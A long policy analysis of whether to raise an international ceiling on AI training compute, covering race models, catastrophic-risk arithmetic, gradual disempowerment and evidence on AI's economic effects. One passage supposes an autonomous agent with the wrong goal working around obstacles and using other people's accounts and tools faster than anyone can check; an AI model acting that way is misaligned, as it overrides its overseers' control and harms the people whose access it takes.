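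A jump need not increase the total risk, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period of very rapid progress with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Each month that people spend with a powerful AI model adds risk, and so does each step to a stronger one. A developer who pauses for 12 months at the start has more compute afterwards and gets through the dangerous levels faster. This lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, even if safety researchers learn nothing during the pause. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because people spend it with a more dangerous model.

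Gan assumes, however, that moving twice as fast doesn't make a given step more dangerous. People who worry about a jump believe it does, and Gan accepts that the result could change if they are right. The percentages also come from forecasters' judgments, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it.

The objection is an argument for ending a ceiling through a series of small rises, with time for testing after each, rather than a sudden repeal. A tenfold rise could be the first, though most of the jump would still be to come. Opponents can accept such a series and still insist on evidence before it starts.

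### What would justify a rise

Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting the restrictions altogether. They include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. Meeting these conditions might take decades. A single tenfold rise should require less, and the reasons for the current limit suggest what would be enough.

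Evidence that the research limits were working would matter most. Inspectors would see every declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so they could compare models of the same size from year to year. If models of a given size stopped improving, the margin for hidden progress could shrink. MIRI says solid predictions might become possible if a halt had effectively stopped progress in algorithms and data. Researchers could test this by using smaller models to predict what a 10^24 FLOP model could do, then training it. Repeated success would be a good reason to trust their predictions for 10^25. The tests would have to cover dangerous abilities as well as exam questions, and researchers would have to publish their predictions before training began.

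Governments would also want to know how much protection safety research provides. Gan shows that this determines whether a regulator can promise both a low monthly risk and a short delay. In his main scenario, no rule lets a regulator keep both promises if safety research might be only half as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody has yet measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk.

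The agreement already allows exceptions for safety evaluations, so the council could approve a few training runs at 10^25 FLOP under close supervision before changing the general limit. The models might still leak. But opponents would have much less reason to oppose raising the limit if the models turned out no stronger than predicted, and if they turned out stronger, governments would find out while only a few such models existed.

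## The argument that AI's economic success increases catastrophic risk

Some supporters of a low ceiling think AI may become more dangerous for the same reasons that it becomes more profitable, so they object to weighing its economic gains against catastrophic risk as if the two were independent. If they are right, a forecast that a higher ceiling would make a lot of money is also a reason to expect more risk from it. Economic success could raise the risk in at least five ways, some of which are much more relevant to a training-compute ceiling than others.

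### Valuable and dangerous for the same reasons

Employers will pay most for AI that can do many kinds of work and carry on without supervision. In Sytsma's simulations for RAND, the largest economic gains came from autonomous agents. Versatility and autonomy also make a system harder to control. An agent that can run a software project for a month has to work around obstacles, use other people's accounts and tools, and act faster than anyone can check its actions. If it has the wrong goal, it can use the same abilities to pursue that goal.

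Barnett also argues that developers would have strong reasons to build a catastrophically dangerous model despite the risk, because it would be very capable. He thinks the temptation may be greatest for models that can automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, most of whom saw serious risks in automating AI research. Eighteen thought it would amplify every other risk from AI. These are opinions, and some interviewees doubted that explosive growth was technically possible.

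The best reply is that customers also pay for reliability. An agent that ignores its instructions or deletes the wrong files is worth less, so companies have a commercial reason to make AI do what people want. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) accepts that market demand or fear of regulation may give companies a profit motive to make AI safe, but warns that fierce competition may distort their calculations.

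Even without that distortion, the market would reward only part of what safety requires. Customers notice failures that happen often and hurt them. They will not notice a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model causes a catastrophe, and most of the victims would not be customers. Developers therefore have a commercial incentive to make models that behave well in ordinary use. That helps, but a model could behave well for years and still be dangerous in a situation that nobody has tested.

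An AI system can also be valuable without posing much catastrophic risk, as with self-driving cars. Value and risk are most strongly correlated in general-purpose agents, which are also the systems developers most want to train with more compute.

### Revenue and larger training runs

A company that earns more can buy more chips, train a larger model and earn more again. It can easily shift spending between training and serving customers because the same chips can do both. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" and divides it among research, model development, customers and internal use. Gan also reports that at least 73 per cent of one leading developer's spending on compute goes on something other than serving paying customers. Investors probably cover part of that, so expected revenue may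 matter as much as current revenue.

Revenue from AI can also pay for safety research. In 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, over four years. Gan considers a larger effort during an 18-month period of very rapid progress, and estimates that moving some compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the period, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service. On these assumptions, which rest on forecasters' judgments, spending revenue on safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But in Gan's model a regulator chooses the allocation, and a company might prefer to spend the money on a better product.

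This mechanism is important without a ceiling, but a ceiling would make it fairly weak. The largest developers can already afford many runs of 10^25 FLOP, so they don't need more revenue to use a higher ceiling, and they couldn't spend it on runs that exceed the ceiling. They would mostly spend their profits on chips for running existing models.

### Racing for a prize

Companies may also take more risks when there is more to win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing through the same kind of rapid period, which ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. Using more ends the period sooner but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

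If there is no catastrophe, every company keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times as much. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning:

Chance for company 1 = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

T is the number of months each company takes, and κ measures how much the market rewards speed. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a company that arrives a year before both its rivals wins 55 per cent of the time instead of a third.

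Suppose one company considers slowing down by a month while the others carry on. Waiting costs it 0.25 per cent of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5 per cent because it is less likely to win. In return, it gets an extra month of safety research. But that makes only its own models safer, and they account for a third of the danger. If V is the reduction in total hazard when all three companies take an extra month, the company will wait only if

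V/3 > 0.25% + 2.5%

so V has to be above 8.25 per cent. (Hazard here is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period.) If the three companies slow down together, none of them loses ground and the whole reduction counts, so they should wait whenever V is above 0.25 per cent. A racing company therefore demands 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as the companies would jointly.

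| | Compute spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race, with the prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race, with a prize worth B | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Race, with a prize worth 9B | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

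The rows for different prizes support the claim that a larger prize makes companies less careful, but only the size of the prize relative to B matters. If AI's success doubled both, each company would have twice as much to win and twice as much to lose in a catastrophe, so all three would behave as before. In this model, higher industry profits make companies race harder only if a larger share of those profits goes to the winner.

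Profit could also attract new competitors. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per cent with four, because each extra company gives the others one more rival, and every company then counts a smaller share of the danger as its own.

The model explains why companies might race but doesn't measure how fast they do. Gan chose κ so that the companies would spend half their compute on capability, and took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is 25 per cent instead, a shared rule lowers it to 4 per cent, a much smaller gain than when it starts at 75 per cent. If it is below about 12 per cent, no value of κ makes companies race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but the researchers weren't asked to assume a period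 of rapid progress. Doing so would probably have raised their answers.

Other work supports this argument but doesn't settle the size of the effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the result stated in its title. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) extends the argument to governments. It argues that officials who can't accept falling behind a rival might tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI, and that a race would make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

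Someone who wants AI to grow quickly can reply that the problem here is the race rather than the profits. A rule that binds every company removes most of the danger in the table without changing the prize. Restraint by one company reduces the danger much less. If one company slows to the speed the rule would set, the others slow only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent.

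A ceiling that applies to every company is a rule of this kind, though it limits the size of training runs instead of the share of compute spent on research. The model is therefore a good argument for having such a ceiling. It is a weaker argument about where to set it, since raising it tenfold would loosen the limit equally for every company and give none a head start.

### Dependence and lobbying

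People may come to depend more on AI the longer they use it. Barnett expects restraint to require greater visible sacrifices as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. Investors are already building data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. People who rely on AI for medical advice or companionship may oppose anything that seems to threaten it. He considers this dependence difficult to reverse.

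The companies will also have more money and influence. Barnett thinks that their leaders rose to their positions partly because they believe in advanced AI, and that they expect enormous personal rewards from building it. He predicts that they will lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against milder regulation, and may use their own models to persuade the public. In one documented case, an AI company apparently paid for an AI-generated news site meant to discredit the company's critics.

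The argument's weakness is that dependence on existing AI is a strong reason not to switch it off but a weaker reason to allow bigger training runs. A hospital that depends on an existing model does not depend on a larger one, and Barnett himself says that letting people keep existing models would make restraint less economically damaging and politically easier. Investors who paid for growth that a ceiling prevents would lose the most from it. There are fewer of them than there are users, but they are better organised.

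Success could also turn people against AI. Barnett notes that job losses and misuse might cancel out the public's support, and anger about jobs would probably be greatest where AI was most profitable. So governments may not find restraint harder in 2036 than now, though AI companies would very likely have more money to spend on opposing it.

### When institutions no longer need people

The last mechanism does not require a rogue AI or an accident. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies and governments mostly serve people's interests, at least roughly. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions can't function without them. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. About 60 per cent of US GDP has gone to labour for over a century.

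If AI does people's work better and more cheaply, governments and firms no longer need people to do it. A government that gets its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. One with automated police can put down protests without worrying that officers will refuse orders. Firms and states that insisted on keeping people in charge would lose out to those that didn't. Each step might look sensible, and GDP could grow quickly throughout, while people gradually lost the power to change course. Kulveit and colleagues think that in the worst case people could be outbid for land, energy or food, which could end in extinction.

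The usual evidence comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens' work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need them. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose rulers have used oil money to give citizens a fairly comfortable life. But those citizens have little say in how they are governed, so the two countries are good examples of the milder outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which people are prosperous but have lost their influence. Norway is a counterexample. It became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil.

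Redistribution would not fully solve the problem. People who lived on payments from the state would no longer be poor, but they would lose their economic power over the state, and it would gain economic power over them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden".

Critics think people would fight back. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that humans will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes only feedback that makes matters worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas in the past people have often organised against technologies and changed how others used them. This is a good objection to the claim that disempowerment is the default, but it doesn't show that the opposition would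 win, particularly if it started only after governments had stopped needing the protesters.

A ceiling would not prevent most of this, because companies and governments could do it by running existing models. A limit of 10^24 FLOP might keep AI from taking over the hardest jobs, but people worried about this mechanism have more reason to care about taxes, ownership and who controls the police than about whether the limit is 10^24 or 10^25.

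### How one rise could lead to the next

These mechanisms suggest that one tenfold rise might lead to others. Suppose governments raise the ceiling from 10^24 to 10^25. Developers train and sell new models, and within a few years they have customers, employees and shareholders who depend on the new limit. When developers ask for 10^26, they can point to real profits and the absence of any disaster. Opponents would have to argue from a danger that hasn't appeared. Developers could then make much the same case for another tenfold rise, to 10^27, which would bring the ceiling up to the leading models of late 2026.

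Profits after one rise in the ceiling would be good evidence that the rise was economically worthwhile, but not that the next one would be safe. Several years without a disaster would be some evidence that models trained with 10^25 FLOP are safe, but much weaker evidence about models trained with 10^26, since the worry is about abilities that appear only in larger models. A government could protect itself by deciding before the first rise what test results it would require for the second, and by excluding revenue from the criteria.

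The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's agreement would give some protection against lobbying for a higher ceiling, since a company would have to persuade both governments. This protection may be weaker than it seems, because companies in both countries would want the increase, and each government might fear that refusing it would lead the other country's companies to cheat.

Other industries show parts of this pattern. Kulveit and colleagues cite tobacco companies, which spent some of their profits over several decades on influencing governments and public attitudes. In the weapons industry, according to Jedlička, the success of the Manhattan Project helped create the military-industrial complex, a network of firms and agencies with an interest in further spending on research with military uses.

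But neither example shows a safety limit rising step by step because the industry was profitable, and tobacco is also evidence against the argument. Many governments eventually banned tobacco advertising and smoking in public places, although the companies were still rich. Wealthy countries also phased out leaded petrol over the industry's objections. Profitable industries seem able to delay regulation for a long time, but not to prevent it forever. Governments could still save many lives by regulating tobacco decades late, but they might not get that chance with a catastrophically dangerous model.

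### Why faster growth might lower total risk

The example of leaded petrol also suggests an argument against all five mechanisms, which is that people demand more safety as they get richer. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that standard economic models predict this and that the data seem consistent with it. If so, economic success could help reduce catastrophic risk.

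Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop the argument furthest. They begin with dangers that already exist, such as nuclear weapons. Suppose, for illustration, that these create a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and that the world needs 100 years of progress to make itself safe. The chance of a catastrophe on the way is about 9.5 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts 50 years and the chance falls to 4.9 per cent. More generally,

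Total risk = ∫ (δ(A) / speed) dA

where A is the level of technology, δ(A) is the yearly risk at that level, and speed is how fast A rises. Going faster means spending less time at every dangerous level. Standing still at a dangerous level makes a catastrophe certain in the end.

Wealth strengthens the effect. In the second part of their model, a society decides how much consumption to give up for safety:

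Consumption = A × x

Yearly risk = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

Here δ̄, α and β are constants, and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep. A poor society sets x at 1 and accepts the danger because it badly needs the goods. As people get richer, extra goods matter less to them and they have more to lose, so they lower x. The yearly risk first rises and then falls, as pollution does in some economic models. In one simulation, the world has about a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

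The result holds only if each doubling of consumption adds less to people's well-being than the one before. Otherwise, people never spend enough on safety, and a catastrophe eventually happens at any speed of growth. Governments also have to respond roughly as well as the model's ideal planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that other researchers consider actual policy on these risks far from optimal.

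The condition that matters most for AI is that the danger comes from having a technology. If it comes from developing one, the model's yearly risk also depends on speed, raised to a power ζ. Without any change in policy, ζ decides the outcome:

- If ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the yearly risk and halves the number of years, so total risk stays the same.
- If ζ is 2, going twice as fast quadruples the yearly risk, so total risk doubles.
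- If ζ is below 1, going faster still lowers total risk.

A good policy response makes it more likely that speed reduces risk, but whether it does remains uncertain. The fear behind a training-compute ceiling is mostly about developing new models, and people who worry about races think haste makes each step more dangerous, meaning that ζ is above 1.

The result also applies to progress in general, whereas a ceiling slows AI but not vaccines or clean energy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that promoting safer technologies while discouraging dangerous ones may work better than speeding up or slowing down everything. They also count bans on risky production methods among the ways a society can lower x, so a ceiling could be the kind of safety measure they expect richer societies to adopt.

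Their work does give a reason not to keep a ceiling too long. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that when risky technology already exists, the growth rate with the lowest total risk is usually above zero and may be high. If larger models would help prevent pandemics or nuclear war, a permanent ceiling would leave the world exposed to them for longer.

Greater wealth may also fail to reduce the risk from AI. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries spend money on dangerous technology because they fear being conquered, and will do so however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that safety measures may never come if AI systems take over important decisions before people realise that growth is making the world more dangerous.

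Companies might also respond to improvements in safety by going faster, which would offset part of the benefit. In Gan's race model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if no company changed speed. But the companies race harder in response, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. Most of the reduction remains, so spending revenue on safety research would still lower the risk somewhat in a race.

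### Estimating the gains and the risks together

These mechanisms are good reasons to think that AI's benefits and risks are correlated, especially because of what general-purpose agents can do. Estimates of a ceiling's cost should therefore use the same forecast of AI for both the growth the ceiling prevents and the risk it removes.

A hypothetical example shows how much it matters to assume the same strength of AI when estimating a ceiling's cost and its effect on risk. Suppose that, if AI turns out to be weak, a ceiling costs 1 per cent of GDP and lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If AI is strong, the ceiling costs 30 per cent of GDP and lowers the chance by 5 percentage points. Each percentage point of risk removed then costs 100 per cent of GDP if AI is weak and 6 per cent if it is strong. A supporter who combined the weak-AI cost with the strong-AI risk reduction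 would get 0.2 per cent, and an opponent who did the opposite would get 3,000 per cent. The two consistent estimates differ by a factor of about 17, and the two inconsistent ones by a factor of 15,000.

Both sides can easily make this mistake. Someone who measures the cost of a ceiling by the growth in Sytsma's Agent World should also consider the dangers of a world in which agents do most of the research. Someone who cites Acemoglu's low ten-year forecast to show that a ceiling is cheap can't fairly assume that AI will be able to take over the world in the same decade.

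Despite the correlation, not every economic gain is dangerous. If a company doubles its revenue by selling an existing model to twice as many hospitals, it hasn't given the model any new abilities. It may have made people more dependent on AI, but much less than replacing the doctors would. Much of the growth in the lower forecasts comes from selling existing models more widely.

A government considering raising the ceiling to 10^25 could therefore ask developers how they expect to make the extra money. Profits from better translation for languages with few speakers would be little reason for concern. If developers expect to profit from agents that can do research for weeks without supervision, the government should want stricter tests before it agrees, and a higher revenue forecast would be a reason to make those tests even stricter.

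## What AI has added to the economy so far

Opponents of a ceiling can point to programmers who produce twice as much as they did in early 2025, and supporters can point to national productivity figures that AI has barely changed. Both are right about the facts, because a large gain in one task can add very little to GDP.

### Two studies of programmers

Researchers know most about AI's effect on programming, where companies adopted AI early and software logs almost everything people do. The first tools were autocomplete that suggested the next few lines of code. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at three companies and found that developers using such a tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the true effect could be anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent.

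Newer tools, called coding agents, can write and test whole features. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with them. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

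He and colleagues estimated how much of this came from AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. They estimate that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026, so the comparison can't show whether AI caused it. Output rose only about 12 per cent when developers started using AI, and the rest of the 1.5-fold gain came as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more.

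The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The April spending works out to roughly $19 per pull request, which is cheap compared with a programmer's time but about 12 times as much as nine months earlier.

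This company was close to an ideal case because it set no limit on AI spending and had a lot of new code. Adopting AI brought a gain of 44 per cent in code collections started in 2022 or later. In older ones the gain was about 12 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound for the industry.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed a far larger group, more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They measured each stage of production up to the release of a finished version. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. The table gives the increases about six months after adoption.

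| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises | Agents that work alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 30% |

The totals add up estimates for different groups of developers, some of whom adopted autocomplete in 2022 and others agents in 2025. Developers may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at two non-AI tools. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other was followed by a 23 per cent rise, so busy periods could explain some of the increase in the table, but probably not most of it.

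### Why more code has not meant as much more software

Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and make sure the parts work together. At the company studied by He and colleagues, the number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The company coped partly by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but these data would not show faults that take years to appear.

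Demirer and colleagues use the idea of weak links to explain the pattern in their results. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage's output rises by a factor A and the human effort stays the same, output at the next stage rises by a factor of

(0.75 × A^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The two constants in this formula (a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of substitution of 0.25) were chosen to fit the autocomplete results. With autocomplete, developers wrote 228 per cent more code, so A is 3.28 at the first step. Applying the formula again at each later stage gives increases fairly close to the actual ones: 54 per cent more files, 30 per cent more commits, 19 per cent more pull requests, 13 per cent more projects and 9 per cent more releases.

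With unlimited code (an infinite A at the first step of the formula) and no other improvement, releases rise by only 9 per cent. So once autocomplete had tripled the amount of code, writing even more would by itself have added almost no releases. Supervised agents raised releases by 20 per cent, more than this maximum, probably because they also help with later stages. The formula is highly simplified, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, but it suggests that a better AI model adds much more if it can take over checking and coordination.

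New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before AI agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed about the same. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have brought users little benefit. That may be slightly too strong, because if 50,000 apps a month were released before, the number with at least ten ratings has risen from 10,500 to 14,000. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where AI might be more valuable.

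The economic estimate depends heavily on which stage of software development people measure. Software makes up about 2 per cent of US GDP. If its value rose in line with releases, a 30 per cent gain in releases for every developer would raise GDP by about 0.6 per cent. The same calculation using the gain in commits would give 3.6 per cent.

### How many firms use AI, and how much

Few workplaces use AI as heavily as software companies do. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share who said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to about 10 per cent by late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business, which raised the figure to about 18 per cent. Use is higher among large firms, reaching 40.7 per cent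 of those with at least 250 employees by October 2026, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026).

Other methods produce higher numbers. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), and found that 69 per cent of firms use AI. Different definitions probably explain much of the difference, since a firm can pay for an AI subscription without having used it in the past two weeks.

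The surveys consistently show that most use is light. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption among US workers as "widespread but shallow", because workers use AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of these fewer than half of workers use it. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, about 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. If AI made them a quarter more productive during those hours, their total output would rise by only about 1 per cent.

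Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Even this forecast may be optimistic, since *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that measured gains at US firms are smaller than the gains executives think they have made.

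### National productivity

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the whole country in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and its effect on aggregate productivity appears to be small so far. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI spread, so they think earlier causes are responsible. The effect on prices is easier to see. Demand from data centres has made memory chips and some other goods more expensive. Software prices have also risen, and together these increases have been large enough to raise inflation.

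Carollo and colleagues published the paper in November 2026 but did most of the analysis in June, so it can't include any effect of models released after June. They think AI will probably eventually have large and lasting effects on productivity.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) looks for an effect by sorting US industries into three groups according to how exposed their work is to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were already having a large effect, the most exposed industries should be pulling ahead faster than before. Soto and colleagues add that a slow start is normal for a general-purpose technology.

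Some economists already see an effect, including Imas, who writes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he changed his mind in March 2026. The national figures had been revised up sharply, and he believes they show signs of gains from AI. It is hard to tell which reading is right, because AI's effect is probably still small compared with the ordinary ups and downs in productivity. If AI raised productivity by 1.4 per cent over three years, as the executives expect, that would be less than half a percentage point a year. The timing favours Carollo and colleagues, because the pickup began before firms were using AI, so AI can't have started it, though it could have helped to sustain it.

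### What GDP can miss

GDP might also fail to record some of what AI does. Many people use chatbots for free, and a service with no price adds nothing directly to GDP. A patient who gets a clear explanation of a test result from a free chatbot is better off, but GDP does not record the benefit.

Statisticians also have to separate price changes from quality changes. If a subscription still costs $20 but the model behind it has become twice as useful, they should count this as a lower price and more output. They make adjustments like this for computers, but even in fast-moving technologies they rarely estimate that quality-adjusted prices fall by as much as 20 or 30 per cent a year, and AI prices have been falling much faster than that.

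The last problem is that firms buy much of the AI as an input to other goods and services. Suppose a law firm sells a contract for $10,000 and spends $1,000 on AI to write it. The contract adds $10,000 to GDP, $1,000 from the AI company and $9,000 from the law firm. If much better AI makes the contract clearer but the price stays the same, the contract still adds $10,000. GDP rises only if the firm sells more contracts or statisticians account for the improvement.

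### How AI output can grow over 2,000 per cent a year

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, try to measure AI's output directly. They use the electricity that US data centres consume for AI, and the power each type of chip needs, to work out how many hours the chips ran. They then multiply those hours by the cost of renting the chips. This gives spending on AI computing of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Little information exists on how companies divide the computing, so Korinek and McKelvey assume that half goes to inference and half to training and research.

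They then adjust for quality. For inference, they track the price of the cheapest model at each level of performance on standard tests. The price per word or word fragment fell by about 97 per cent a year, but answers also became 2.2 times as long, so the price of the same useful output fell by about 94 per cent, or 16-fold. For training, they use the familiar threefold annual gain from better algorithms.

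| Growth in 2025 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | 2.4 |
| Inference output per dollar | 16 |
| **Inference output** | **39** |
| Physical computing power | 3.1 |
| Training progress per unit of computing | about 3 |
| **Training output** | **9** |
| **All AI output (average of the two)** | **24** |

A 24-fold increase is growth of about 2,300 per cent. The number depends a lot on the assumed split between training and inference. If inference were only 30 per cent of the total, the same arithmetic would give about 1,700 per cent. It also depends on whether test scores reflect usefulness, which Korinek and McKelvey describe as uncertain. (Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, but did this research in his other posts.)

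Such rapid growth can have little effect on GDP because people buy most of the extra output only after it has become very cheap. Suppose a company pays $100 for 1,000 document summaries, at 10 cents each. The price then falls 16-fold, to about 0.6 cents, and the company spends $242 on almost 39,000 summaries. Its use of AI has grown about as fast as in the table. But if its needs haven't changed, each extra summary is worth between 0.6 and 10 cents to it, because it buys them at the new price but didn't at the old one. Together, the extra summaries are worth between $240 and $3,800, depending on how quickly the value of each additional summary falls.

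Conventional statistics would mainly show the rise in spending from $100 to $242. This understates the gain, but valuing every summary at the old price would overstate it. The national estimate has the same problem. Korinek and McKelvey put AI's contribution to the economy in 2025 at about $250 billion, roughly the revenue of US passenger airlines and a little under 1 per cent of US GDP. At 2023 prices, it would be $31 trillion, about as much as the entire US economy produces, but nobody would have bought nearly that much AI at those prices.

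Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) similarly objects that, beyond some point, more speed and power may be worth less and less to users. Korinek and McKelvey largely agree. As an upper bound, they calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed directly into final goods and services. They don't claim that the error in today's GDP figures is large. Economists once suspected that GDP missed much of the internet's value, and they did find an error, but it was too small to explain slow productivity growth.

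However, Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually differ from better chips and websites, which helped people work, because it might replace workers. Customers would then compare its price with a worker's wage instead of the price of last year's model. Its price might then fall more slowly, and more of the growth in AI output would show up in GDP.

### What the data say about a ceiling

Like the experiments behind the task-based forecasts, these figures measure the value of existing models. Larger models could still add a lot to GDP, even if the effect so far is small. Most proposals for a ceiling would also leave existing models in use, so a ceiling wouldn't necessarily undo the doubling of pull requests.

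The data support the view that people would keep gaining from existing models for some years under a ceiling on training compute. Most firms still make little use of AI, and developers in the study by He and colleagues gained more as they used it more.

Falling prices would help too, but a ceiling could slow the decline. Korinek and McKelvey's *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* identifies better algorithms as the main cause of growth in AI output, ahead of better chips and more data centres. Some of the benefit of better algorithms comes through small new models that match larger old ones, and a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would also rule out some of these small models, such as DeepSeek-R1. MIRI's restrictions on research into algorithms and chips would slow the fall in prices further.

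The most relevant evidence would show what each new model adds, and the two studies of programmers disagree on this. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, soon after its release. The developers' gains were fairly steady for several months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. In the other study, He and colleagues tested for the same effect and found that AI users did not gain more than non-users after that release or two others.

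Both results have weaknesses. Demirer and colleagues compare developers with others from a year earlier, so anything else that made programmers more active in late 2025 would look like an effect of the new model. At the company studied by He and colleagues, only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last of the three releases, which makes the comparison imprecise. People who didn't use AI themselves may also have benefited from the new models through automated reviewers. Neither study measures how much of any productivity gain from Opus 4.5 came from more training compute and how much from better methods.

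## How much future growth depends on larger training runs

The cost of a ceiling on training compute depends on training dependence, which is the share of AI's future economic value that requires new training runs above the ceiling. The larger that share, the more the ceiling would cost. If AI would add $1,000 billion to output without a ceiling, and people could still get $600 billion of that from models they may use or train under the ceiling, training dependence is 40 per cent.

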